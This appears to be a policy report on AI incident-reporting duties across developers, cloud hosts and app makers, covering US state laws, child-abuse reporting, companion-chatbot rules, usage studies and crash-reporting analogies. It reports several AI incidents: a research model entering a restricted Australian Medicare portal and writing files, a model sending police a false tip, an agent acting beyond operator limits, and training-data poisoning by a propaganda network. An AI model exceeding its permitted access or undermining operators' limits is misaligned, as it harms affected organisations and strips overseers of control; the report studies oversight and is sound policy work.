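California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to alert officials to serious risks from the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". There are good reasons to put the duties on large developers. A company with $500 million in revenue, unlike a five-person app maker, can afford a team that investigates incidents around the clock. If a model can help someone make a nerve agent, its developer can correct the model for every product that uses it, while an app maker can fix only its own product.

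Clear thresholds also help. A company usually knows how much computing it plans to use and what it earned last year, so it can tell in advance whether the law applies. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to favour ones that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify. A rule for every business whose AI product contributed to harm would leave thousands of firms unsure whether it covered them, and might send a small state office more reports than it could handle.

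Those arguments support giving developers a duty, but they don't show that only developers should have it. Matias and Zhang, who want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, object that much of the harm appears where developers can't see it. The warehouse case supports their objection even by the lawmakers' own criteria, because it involves a frontier model and a loss of control. Requiring app makers to tell developers about injuries such as the broken hand in that case would burden very few firms, because AI agents rarely cause them.

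California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. New York could act sooner, because S. 8828 lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps ask developers how they collect complaints from companies that build on their models. It would have more trouble extending reporting duties to app makers, because the law doesn't regulate them.

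### The federal position

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older rules that cover some incidents. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules apply to whichever company suffers the breach, which can be a cloud host or an app maker, but they would not cover the lump-sum error or the broken hand.

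In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, went further by telling developers to report any incident with their models at once and repair the damage promptly. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. Hoefer cites no statute or penalty behind the demand, so a developer that ignored it would risk angering the White House but might not be breaking any law. The demand seems broad enough to include incidents in a third party's product, but a developer can't report incidents it hasn't heard about.

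The day after the task force gave Michael that job, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody told an agent to take and that undermines the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The agencies also define near misses and offer channels for sharing information about them, which the state laws don't do. They ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause before restarting it.

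The warehouse agent's behaviour fits this definition well, but the practices deal with training and evaluation, and the agent was already in use. The practices also exclude incidents caused primarily by an attacker directing the agent, so they would not cover most misuse through stolen or resold accounts.

Hoefer warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. The states' exemptions from public records requests only partly address this risk, because they don't necessarily keep a report out of a lawsuit.

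A federal system could eventually replace some state reports. All three states let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. Developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept the federal rules only if they included independent audits. The October practices are unlikely to qualify as they stand, because the state laws also cover models that customers are already using.

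Congress is also considering bills. In September, Merken and Scarcella described one that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care on companies and let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that they were taking precautions.

### The Medicare breach

The warehouse developer has a duty to report but no information. OpenAI was in nearly the opposite position when one of its research models, while looking into healthcare costs, entered a restricted part of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The breach happened on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After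 Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what the model did. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that the model reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither side had found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

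The website let anyone request statistics anonymously, so Services Australia may not have been able to identify the visitor from its logs. OpenAI was much better placed to do so. The delay may also have made the investigation harder, since organisations often delete old logs. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems may have been compromised, and an earlier warning would have let officials check them sooner. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

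SB 53 was already in force, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was injured, the harm was far below the catastrophic threshold, and there is no sign in the published accounts that the model deceived OpenAI. Even if the model had deceived it, OpenAI would have had to send its report to California's Office of Emergency Services. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into, unless that organisation is a suitable authority to warn about imminent danger.

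A shorter deadline would not necessarily have helped either. The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to notice the breach, but the state deadlines start only once a developer learns of an incident. Detection was also slow when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and that the police heard in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so with a 72-hour deadline the police would have heard a few days sooner at most.

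## Child abuse material and companion chatbots: duties on the company that knows or serves the user

California, New York and Illinois require incident reports only from companies that have trained very large models. Two other US rules can apply to a cloud host or a three-person app maker, because they depend on what a company knows or whom it serves. Federal law requires any online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it. A California law, SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service.

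### The federal duty

The federal rule, section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Reporting requirements of providers*), applies to providers, meaning companies that let the public communicate online or that store or process the public's data. A provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of apparent child abuse material must report it "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs the CyberTipline and makes the reports available to police. Since May 2024, providers have also had to report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children online.

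A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. The maximum fine for a three-person app maker is therefore about 70% of the maximum for Meta.

The law doesn't require providers to monitor their users or to "search, screen, or scan" for abuse material. When providers do report, they decide what to include at their "sole discretion", so a company can comply with a report that gives police no information about whom to look for.

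### An image that fails on Bedrock

Suppose a small firm sells an app that retouches family photos, using another company's image model on Amazon Bedrock. A user uploads an abuse image and asks the app to alter it. Going by AWS's documentation, this could follow:

1. The app maker's server sends the image and the user's instruction to Bedrock, with the app maker's account key.
2. Bedrock's automated detector flags the image, blocks the request and returns an error called a ValidationException.
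3. AWS stores the image, and its staff look at it to decide whether it is abuse material.
4. AWS reports it to NCMEC.
5. The app tells the user that something went wrong.

AWS says only that it "may" do each of these things. But once a reviewer has recognised the image, AWS has actual knowledge and must report it. It is less clear whether an unchecked automated match counts as knowledge.

AWS's report can include the image, the time and the name of the account holder, which is the app maker, but it can't name the user unless the request identified him. The app maker has his email address, his payment details and probably his internet address, but it doesn't know that they are needed for a report. Bedrock returns the same error for ordinary faults, such as a badly formed request, so an engineer who saw it would have no particular reason to think of child abuse. An error code alone would hardly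 give the app maker actual knowledge, so it probably has no duty to report.

AWS warns customers that the law may require them to take further steps. AWS doesn't promise to tell them which request it reported, though it may email an account holder about suspected violations. By default, the model's developer receives no prompts or outputs from Bedrock, so it has no knowledge and no duty either.

The police could still find the user by going to the app maker with a court order, if the app maker has kept its records. A company that files a report must preserve the report's contents for a year, so AWS would have to keep the image. But the app maker, which has filed nothing, could delete the user's login history the next day.

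This arrangement can also produce duplicate reports. If the user tries five times because the app told him to try again, AWS might file five reports. If an employee of the app maker then opens the upload and recognises what it is, the app maker must file a sixth, which would be useful because it would name the user. NCMEC's software recognises images that NCMEC staff have already labelled, so it could probably connect the two companies' reports if both attached the file.

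AWS could avoid much of this by telling a named contact at the app maker which request it had reported. It would need to be careful, because the offender might work there or an employee might warn him. But AWS could consult the police about the difficult cases, and in most of the others the app maker could supply the missing name within a day.

### The latest counts

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and Anthropic's transparency hub (2026) cover the first half of 2026. Amazon's latest figures cover all of 2025.

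| Company | Period | Reports to NCMEC | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 pieces of content |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | 12,614 from matches with known material, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material, 193 about grooming, trafficking and similar dangers |
| Amazon | 2025 | 1,120,171 | 26,500 confirmed |

(Anthropic's three categories add up to 254 fewer than its total, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

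OpenAI's count rose 69% from the 75,027 reports it filed in the first half of 2025. That could reflect more users, better detection or more abuse. OpenAI says it may report the same user or image several times and counts follow-up reports separately, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders.

None of these totals shows how much abuse happens in other companies' products. OpenAI doesn't report figures for ChatGPT separately from those for apps that use its API. Anthropic says its detection covers its "first-party services", which seems to exclude Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

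Amazon gives no figure for reports from Bedrock, but the number appears to be small. Of Amazon's 1,120,171 reports, 1,098,047 came from scans of training data, which leaves 22,124. Amazon Photos, its photo storage service, reported 21,437 images. If each image led to one report, fewer than 700 reports came from all the other services combined, including Bedrock. People may rarely send abuse images through Bedrock, app makers may block them first, or the detector may miss many of them.

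### Reports that police could not use

The training-data reports show how little a report can contain. Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before training its own models, and it reported every apparent match. NCMEC found none of the 1.1 million reports actionable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). A representative told NCMEC that Amazon had intentionally designed the systems not to collect or retain information about the content or the user.

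Amazon's defence is partly reasonable. Material copied from the public web did not come from a customer, and Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable. But Amazon could have said where it found each image. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relates that NCMEC said the reports did not include even the file or its hash, a digital fingerprint that identifies an image.

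In April 2026 Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, that human reviewers had judged 99.60% of the reports to be false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671.

NCMEC's form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which a company might tick for an image that a model made, a request for one, or an old photograph in training data. Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that label in the first half of 2025. Amazon said none of its reports involved AI-generated material, but the press presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the public misunderstood the reports for months. Pfefferkorn, a researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about these reports, wanted NCMEC to replace the checkbox with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its systems but that companies would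 still choose what to tell it.

Reports about actual users had gaps as well. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists companies that filed at least 100 reports, more than half of which lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. Besides Amazon AI Services, the list includes xAI, Invoke AI and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI companion chatbots. Invoke AI filed 2,838 reports, none with a usable location. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 133,000 reports that involved generative AI in some way but contained too little detail to show how anyone had used it.

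Public pressure improved companies' reports when the law had not. Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April, and by August NCMEC was describing their reports as "significantly improved", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon's staff now check web matches before filing and include the source address. More than 90% of xAI's reports were originally unusable, and xAI resubmitted them with users' details. It now also includes the prompt when a case involves image generation.

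NCMEC also complained about duplicate reports, though the published examples each involve a single company. The Senate Judiciary Committee traces about 3,900 duplicates from 2025 to a technical fault at Meta. Discord now combines its reports into 12-hour batches, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Nobody appears to have counted how often a host and an app maker reported the same upload.

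### California's rule for companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) places its duties on the operator, meaning whoever offers a companion chatbot platform to people in California. A companion chatbot is one that can sustain a relationship with its user, as in the state's ban on chatbot toys. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, video-game characters that can't discuss sensitive topics, and simple voice assistants.

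An operator may not run a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027 it must send an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must contain:

- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year;
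- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts;
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from giving responses about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The first report will cover 2026, so an operator that hasn't been counting since January will have trouble producing a figure.

The report may contain "only" this information, and nothing that identifies a user. The privacy rule is sensible, because users may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. But the restriction also excludes harmless facts that would help readers interpret the figures, such as the number of users or the name of the underlying model. From the count alone, readers can't tell whether an app with 2,000 referrals is dangerous, careful or just popular.

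The count also leaves out the worst failures. It goes up when the chatbot recognises that a user is suicidal and gives him a hotline number, but not when it misses the signs and he kills himself. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to undergo outside audits and to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law requires neither, although the state would have learned more about the product from a count of how often the chatbot raised them.

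### Who the operator is, and what the developer learns

Suppose three people run a companion app on a large developer's model. They are the operator because they chose the character's personality, sell the subscriptions, and are the ones Californians download the app from. The developer has supplied a component. If the developer also offers its own chatbot directly to Californians, and that chatbot can sustain a relationship with them, the developer is the operator of that chatbot.

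If a user writes that he doesn't want to be alive and the app shows a banner with a crisis line, the app maker adds one to its tally. If the model mentions the hotline in its reply, it isn't clear whether the operator has "issued" a notification. The app maker can easily log a banner, but it would have to search the model's answers to count these replies.

SB 243 doesn't require the app maker to tell the developer about any of this. The developer may still see the conversation under its own monitoring rules if the app connects directly to its API, but by default the developer won't see it if the app runs on Bedrock. The state's website might eventually show that the app issued 900 referrals, but the developer couldn't tell from the report which model was involved. If its model had started encouraging users' despair after an update, the evidence would be spread across many app makers' totals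 and appear a year late.

Anyone harmed by a violation of the law can sue the operator for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The developer might learn more about a failure from the resulting court papers than from the annual report.

### Similar laws in 2026

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026. All twelve laws require protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

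Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the rules in Oregon and Washington beside California's:

| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Operator | Whoever makes the platform available | Whoever controls the chatbot or platform, or makes it available | Whoever makes the chatbot available or controls access to it |
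| Yearly number of referrals goes to | The Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts it | A public website, by 31 December | The operator's website and app |

Washington's law probably doesn't cover a developer just because it can shut off an app maker's account. The word "controls" could in theory include such a developer, but the law's definition of a user mentions operators and developers separately. Oregon's definition of a companion is narrower than the others, covering only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. An app without a memory would therefore not be covered.

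California added a second law on 10 September. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a 16-year-old who died by suicide after interacting with ChatGPT, protects users under 18. It requires risk assessments, crisis protocols and independent audits of child safety, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). An auditor could find a warning sign that the company missed, which a count of referrals would not include. Xinhua's summary does not mention a duty to report individual incidents or to inform the model's developer.

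### Looking away, and small operators

A duty triggered by knowledge can give a company a reason not to look. If AWS switched off its image detector, the photo app's user would still get his altered picture, but AWS would have nothing to report. Amazon's experience with training data could also discourage other companies from checking theirs. Amazon scanned voluntarily and set its filter to flag too much so as not to miss anything, which led to a Senate inquiry. A developer that never checked would have had no reports for senators to criticise.

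Many companies seem either to find little abuse material or not to look for it. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 filed a report in 2025. NCMEC also offers companies a list of hashes of known images for voluntary use, and 78 use it. Some of the others may host nothing that needs scanning, or have their own tools. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter asking NCMEC which companies had neither registered nor reported even after NCMEC contacted them, and which of those had AI products that appeared in other companies' reports. The answers would help show how many app makers are missing from the reporting system.

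However, ordering companies to search could lead to fewer convictions, even if it uncovered more offenders. American courts generally treat a company's voluntary scan as a private search, which doesn't need a warrant. If Congress made scanning compulsory, a defendant could argue that the company had searched his files on the government's behalf, and a judge might exclude the evidence. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), an appeals court rejected that argument about AOL's scanning, partly because the law did not require AOL to scan. Compulsory scanning would also mean inspecting the private files of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

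The operator's duty in SB 243 is harder to avoid through ignorance, because a companion app can't lawfully run without a protocol and the operator must measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods". But the annual count of referrals still rewards weak detection to some extent. An app that recognises only the word "suicide" will issue fewer referrals than one that notices when a teenager starts giving away his possessions, and may look safer on the state's website.

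The duty can also fall on the firm least able to carry it out well. The three people who run the companion app probably don't include a psychologist, while the developer may have a team that has studied thousands of such conversations. The operator is still a reasonable choice because it knows the product is a companion, can show a hotline banner, and can contact the user. The developer can't do any of this when its model is served through Bedrock. It could still make the operator's work much easier by supplying a tested detector with the model, and a developer that already runs such a detector in its own chatbot would have few good reasons not to share it.

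## What log-based figures leave out: usage studies and crash reports

California's SB 243 requires operators to count crisis referrals, but the count includes only users whose distress the software detected. Studies of how people use AI are also incomplete, because each draws on records from only some of the routes to a model. If the benefits app runs on Amazon Bedrock, none of the four main studies would count the resident's application. An incident count based on the same records would also miss such products.

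### Four studies and their samples

Two of the studies come from developers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers ChatGPT, and the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index covers Claude. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) studied traffic through the routing service OpenRouter. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute instead counted the tools that programmers publish for AI agents.

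| Study | Sample | One main result | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Messages from individual ChatGPT accounts, July 2024 to September 2026 | About a third of requests are for work | Business accounts, the Codex coding agent, apps built on the API |
| Anthropic | A daily sample of Claude sessions and direct API traffic, spring 2026 | 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produce an identifiable output, most often an explanation | Apparently, Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds |
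| Aubakirova and Midha | More than 100 trillion tokens | Programming accounts for 58% of tokens | All traffic that doesn't pass through OpenRouter |
| Stein | 177,436 public tools, November 2024 to February 2026 | 67% of the tools are for software and IT | Private tools, and whether anyone uses a tool after installing it |

OpenAI's series grew out of *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. The paper found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The sample was 1.58 million messages from adults with consumer accounts, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*.

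In the latest figures, work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of ChatGPT requests, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). Coding help is down to 4.6%, according to his *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). These figures don't establish that people are giving up on AI at work, because the data leave out some work use. They exclude Codex, which OpenAI said was probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). They also exclude staff whose office moves them from personal accounts to a company account. Some of the fall may be real, or may come from new users who mostly make personal requests, such as for recipes, but we can't separate these explanations using this data.

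Anthropic's index includes some business use because it covers the 1P API, which Anthropic defines as "API traffic routed directly through Anthropic". Stein's comparison of earlier studies shows that API use differs considerably from use on Claude.ai. In Anthropic's data for November 2025, computing and mathematical work made up 36.0% of conversations on Claude.ai and 51.7% of API use, while education made up 16.2% and 4.1%, respectively. Customers who use Claude through Bedrock may differ from both groups, since many of them are banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses.

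OpenRouter has the advantage of seeing usage across many companies' models, because it routes requests from more than five million developers to over 300 models. Its study used metadata and measured tokens instead of conversations, according to OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report*. A coding agent that reads a whole program uses far more tokens than someone who asks for a synonym, so programming's share of use will look larger than it would in a count of requests. The study also assigns traffic to countries by customers' billing location, not by where their users are.

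Stein studied the tools available to AI agents without using any developer's logs. Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and programmers publish the connecting programs, called MCP servers, on sites such as GitHub. Stein found 19,388 of these servers and classified the tools they contain. He estimated popularity from download records, which he could match to only 3,854 servers. Tools that let an agent change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A financial regulator could have spotted that trend without asking any AI company for data.

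Stein's figures count downloads, so he checked them against Smithery, a registry that records actual uses. IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads. He concludes that his sample leans slightly towards developers. It also leaves out connectors already built into products such as Claude.ai, which people without programming skills are more likely to use.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

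Developers can publish such figures without having staff read people's messages. OpenAI described its method in notes to the first version of its data:

1. OpenAI takes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adults' individual accounts and strips out personal details.
2. A language model reads each message, along with the earlier part of the conversation, and picks a label from a fixed list. It also answers questions such as whether the message is probably part of someone's job. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counts as work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" does not.
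3. Software merges the detailed labels into seven broad topics and counts the messages in each.
4. It adds random noise to the counts and publishes the resulting shares.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single message from the published figures. OpenAI set the limit, called ε, at 2. Apart from a tiny permitted chance of failure, adding or removing one message can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. One message can affect up to 21 of the tables and has a weight of at most 1.5 in each, so OpenAI scales the noise to a maximum effect of 1.5 × √21, or about 6.9. Noise on that scale barely changes a global share based on 100,000 messages, but it can distort figures for a small US state. The guarantee covers each message separately, so someone who sends hundreds of messages has weaker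 protection.

Anthropic has Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts. It also derives categories from the data. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude names the groups.

Labels can be wrong. Stein had 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning check 100 tools each, and they agreed with Claude's choice of task area 78% of the time. They also often disagreed with one another, so part of the problem is that many tools fit several categories.

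Even a label that perfectly described the benefits app's task would not show whether the app did it correctly. The resident's application might get the same label, "assess eligibility", as thousands of correct decisions. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic also had Claude judge how successful it had been in each conversation. In the resident's case, Claude would see an income, a threshold and a clear answer, and would probably record a success.

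### How a missing route changes the result

Suppose a developer wants to publish the share of its model's use that comes from public services. The figures below are invented.

| Route | Requests a month | From public services | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | 50 million | 0.5 million | 1% |
| Direct API customers | 20 million | 0.8 million | 4% |
| Cloud hosts | 25 million | 5 million | 20% |
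| Resellers | 5 million | 0.3 million | 6% |
| All routes | 100 million | 6.6 million | 6.6% |

The developer can't read the cloud hosts' traffic and can't identify the resellers' customers, so it analyses only the first two routes. It finds 1.3 million public-service requests out of 70 million and publishes a share of 1.9%. The true share is 6.6%, about three and a half times as high, because governments in this example prefer to buy through cloud hosts. If every route had the same mix of customers, leaving some routes out would not change the share.

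Trends can mislead as well. If an agency that sends 400,000 requests a month moves from the direct API to a cloud host, the published government share falls from 1.9% to 1.3%. A newspaper might then report that governments are abandoning AI, even though one agency has only changed its supplier.

The developer could prevent much of this by publishing the volume it left out. Readers who knew that 30 million requests were missing could work out that the true share lay between 1.3%, if none of them came from public services, and 31.3%, if all of them did. That range is too wide to help much with planning, but readers would know not to treat 1.9% as the share for the whole market. A cloud host could narrow the range by publishing the share of its own requests that come from public services, without showing the developer any prompts.

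### What developers disclose

Few developers disclose much about use of any kind. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. Its 2025 edition gave 13 companies an average score of about 40, down from 58 the year before. They were most secretive about their training data, the computing they used, and the use and effects of their models after release. The drop does not mean that each company became more secretive, because the researchers changed some questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek.

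OpenAI has since released much more about its own chatbot. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes figures the company published in October on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. These figures still cover only individual ChatGPT accounts, so a city can't learn anything from them about the apps it buys.

Outsiders usually have to accept the questions developers choose to ask. Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs". In its pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the totals. A group could study benefit decisions this way, but Anthropic would still have to find them in traffic it can see.

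Users can also give researchers their own records. Another study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) recruited people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays for small online tasks. Participants exported their complete ChatGPT histories, and a program on their own devices removed names and contact details before upload. Donated histories let researchers follow one person for years without a developer's help. But people who take paid tasks online are not typical users, and the method works only for products with an account and an export button. The resident has neither, and the city's website never gave her a record of what the model wrote about her.

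### Crash reports for driver assistance

In the car industry, companies with different records already report crashes to the same authority. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers self-driving vehicles and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road.

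Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company must report a Level 2 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and one of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital;
- the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag went off.

The company must report the crash within five days of learning of it. Before the 2025 amendment, it had to send a first report within one day, and it also had to report Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rules instead of safer cars.

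A company can learn of a crash from a customer's complaint, a lawsuit, the news or any other source. Some cars also send data to their maker automatically after a serious crash. The makers of other cars may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and may then have to take the driver's word for whether the system was on. When NHTSA first published its data in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 Level 2 crashes and Honda for 90. Tesla had many connected cars on the road, while Honda said its reports relied on unverified statements from customers.

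NHTSA warns readers not to use the counts to compare manufacturers. Manufacturers differ in what their cars record and transmit, and the counts don't account for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel. Several companies may also report the same crash. The figures for Tesla and Honda therefore can't show whose system was safer, but they can reveal that a particular kind of crash keeps happening, which gives NHTSA a reason to investigate.

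Automatically collected data is incomplete too. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an air bag or a similar device. Only about 18% of the crashes that police record set off an air bag. Tesla could also miss a crash if the car had no mobile signal or the crash broke its antenna.

A developer that serves its customers directly and keeps their prompts for 30 days can look for incidents in its own records, much as a maker of connected cars can. A developer that sells mainly through Bedrock has to wait for someone to write in, because AWS holds any records under the current retention rules. If both models failed equally often, the first developer would know of more incidents and report more, so an authority that ranked companies by raw counts would rate it as more dangerous.

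Dividing incidents by use would help only if both numbers covered the same routes. Suppose the developer in the invented example learns of 13 wrongful benefit refusals, all from its own chatbot and direct customers. Dividing these by the 1.3 million public-service requests on those routes gives 10 per million, but dividing them by all 6.6 million gives about 2 per million, which makes the model look five times as safe.

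On NHTSA's form, companies state how they found out about the crash, for example from the car's own data, a complaint or the police. A simple improvement would be to include the same question in AI incident reports, along with the route by which the customer reached the model. If a developer reported 200 incidents from its own monitoring and none from cloud customers, officials would know to start by asking about the cloud customers.

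### Harms that monitoring misses

Monitoring misses many incidents even in generative AI cloud services, where Yan and colleagues found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only known incidents, so it leaves out any that neither a person nor a monitor noticed. Sidhu and colleagues expect harms with diffuse effects to be especially hard for companies to detect.

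Other harms are visible mainly in logs. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. A psychiatrist might see three of these people and have no way of knowing about the rest. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for this situation, in which developers hold most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them. The estimate covers only ChatGPT. For a companion app built on the same model, the signs would be in the app maker's records, if it kept any.

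Gomez and colleagues used ten cases to test an escalation framework, a set of rules for deciding which incidents need international attention. Two of the cases involved campaigns linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In one, operators used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles and spread them through Doppelgänger, a network that impersonates real news outlets. In the other, Pravda, a network of more than 280 websites, published propaganda for AI developers to collect as training data. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found in an audit that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

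Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the pattern; AI companies did not find it through their telemetry. Gomez and colleagues conclude that even "perfect cross-developer visibility" would not have detected it. That conclusion is probably too strong for Doppelgänger, because OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had closed accounts linked to the network, which had used OpenAI's models to write comments and translate articles. But a developer that finds a few such accounts sees only some text and a payment method, and can't tell from these who funds the campaign or which fake news sites belong to it.

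The conclusion is much more convincing for Pravda. Its operators didn't need an account with any developer, since they could publish web pages and wait for crawlers to copy them. If a student later asked a chatbot about the war in Ukraine and got a false answer, the log would show an ordinary question and a fluent reply. NewsGuard found the problem by asking chatbots about claims it already knew were false.

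## Proposals for reporting across the whole chain

Outsiders exposed the Pravda network, so a system that took reports only from AI companies would probably have missed it. Existing laws have a related gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty in the laws it examined covers one actor's part, such as a developer's model or a deployer's use of it. None requires anyone to combine reports across providers, so no one is responsible for noticing when the same fault appears in several companies' models. Four proposals would bring more of the chain into reporting.

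### Who reports, and to whom

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, rail, pesticides and nuclear power. They identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system for general-purpose AI has to make.

| Choice | Options | What it settles for app makers and cloud hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | How candid they can afford to be |
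| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Whether they have a channel, and whether anyone reports to them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Whether a wrongful benefit refusal counts |
| Level of risk | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, harm | Whether a mistake that a clerk corrected counts |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether they may keep quiet |
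| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Who learns which firm reported |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Whether they hear about failures elsewhere |

Whether a reporting system covers intermediaries depends on who reports to whom and whether reporting is mandatory. California, New York and Illinois require reports only from frontier developers, which leaves out app makers and hosts. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles on AI incident reporting and found that 13 did not specify who would submit reports, who would receive them, or both.

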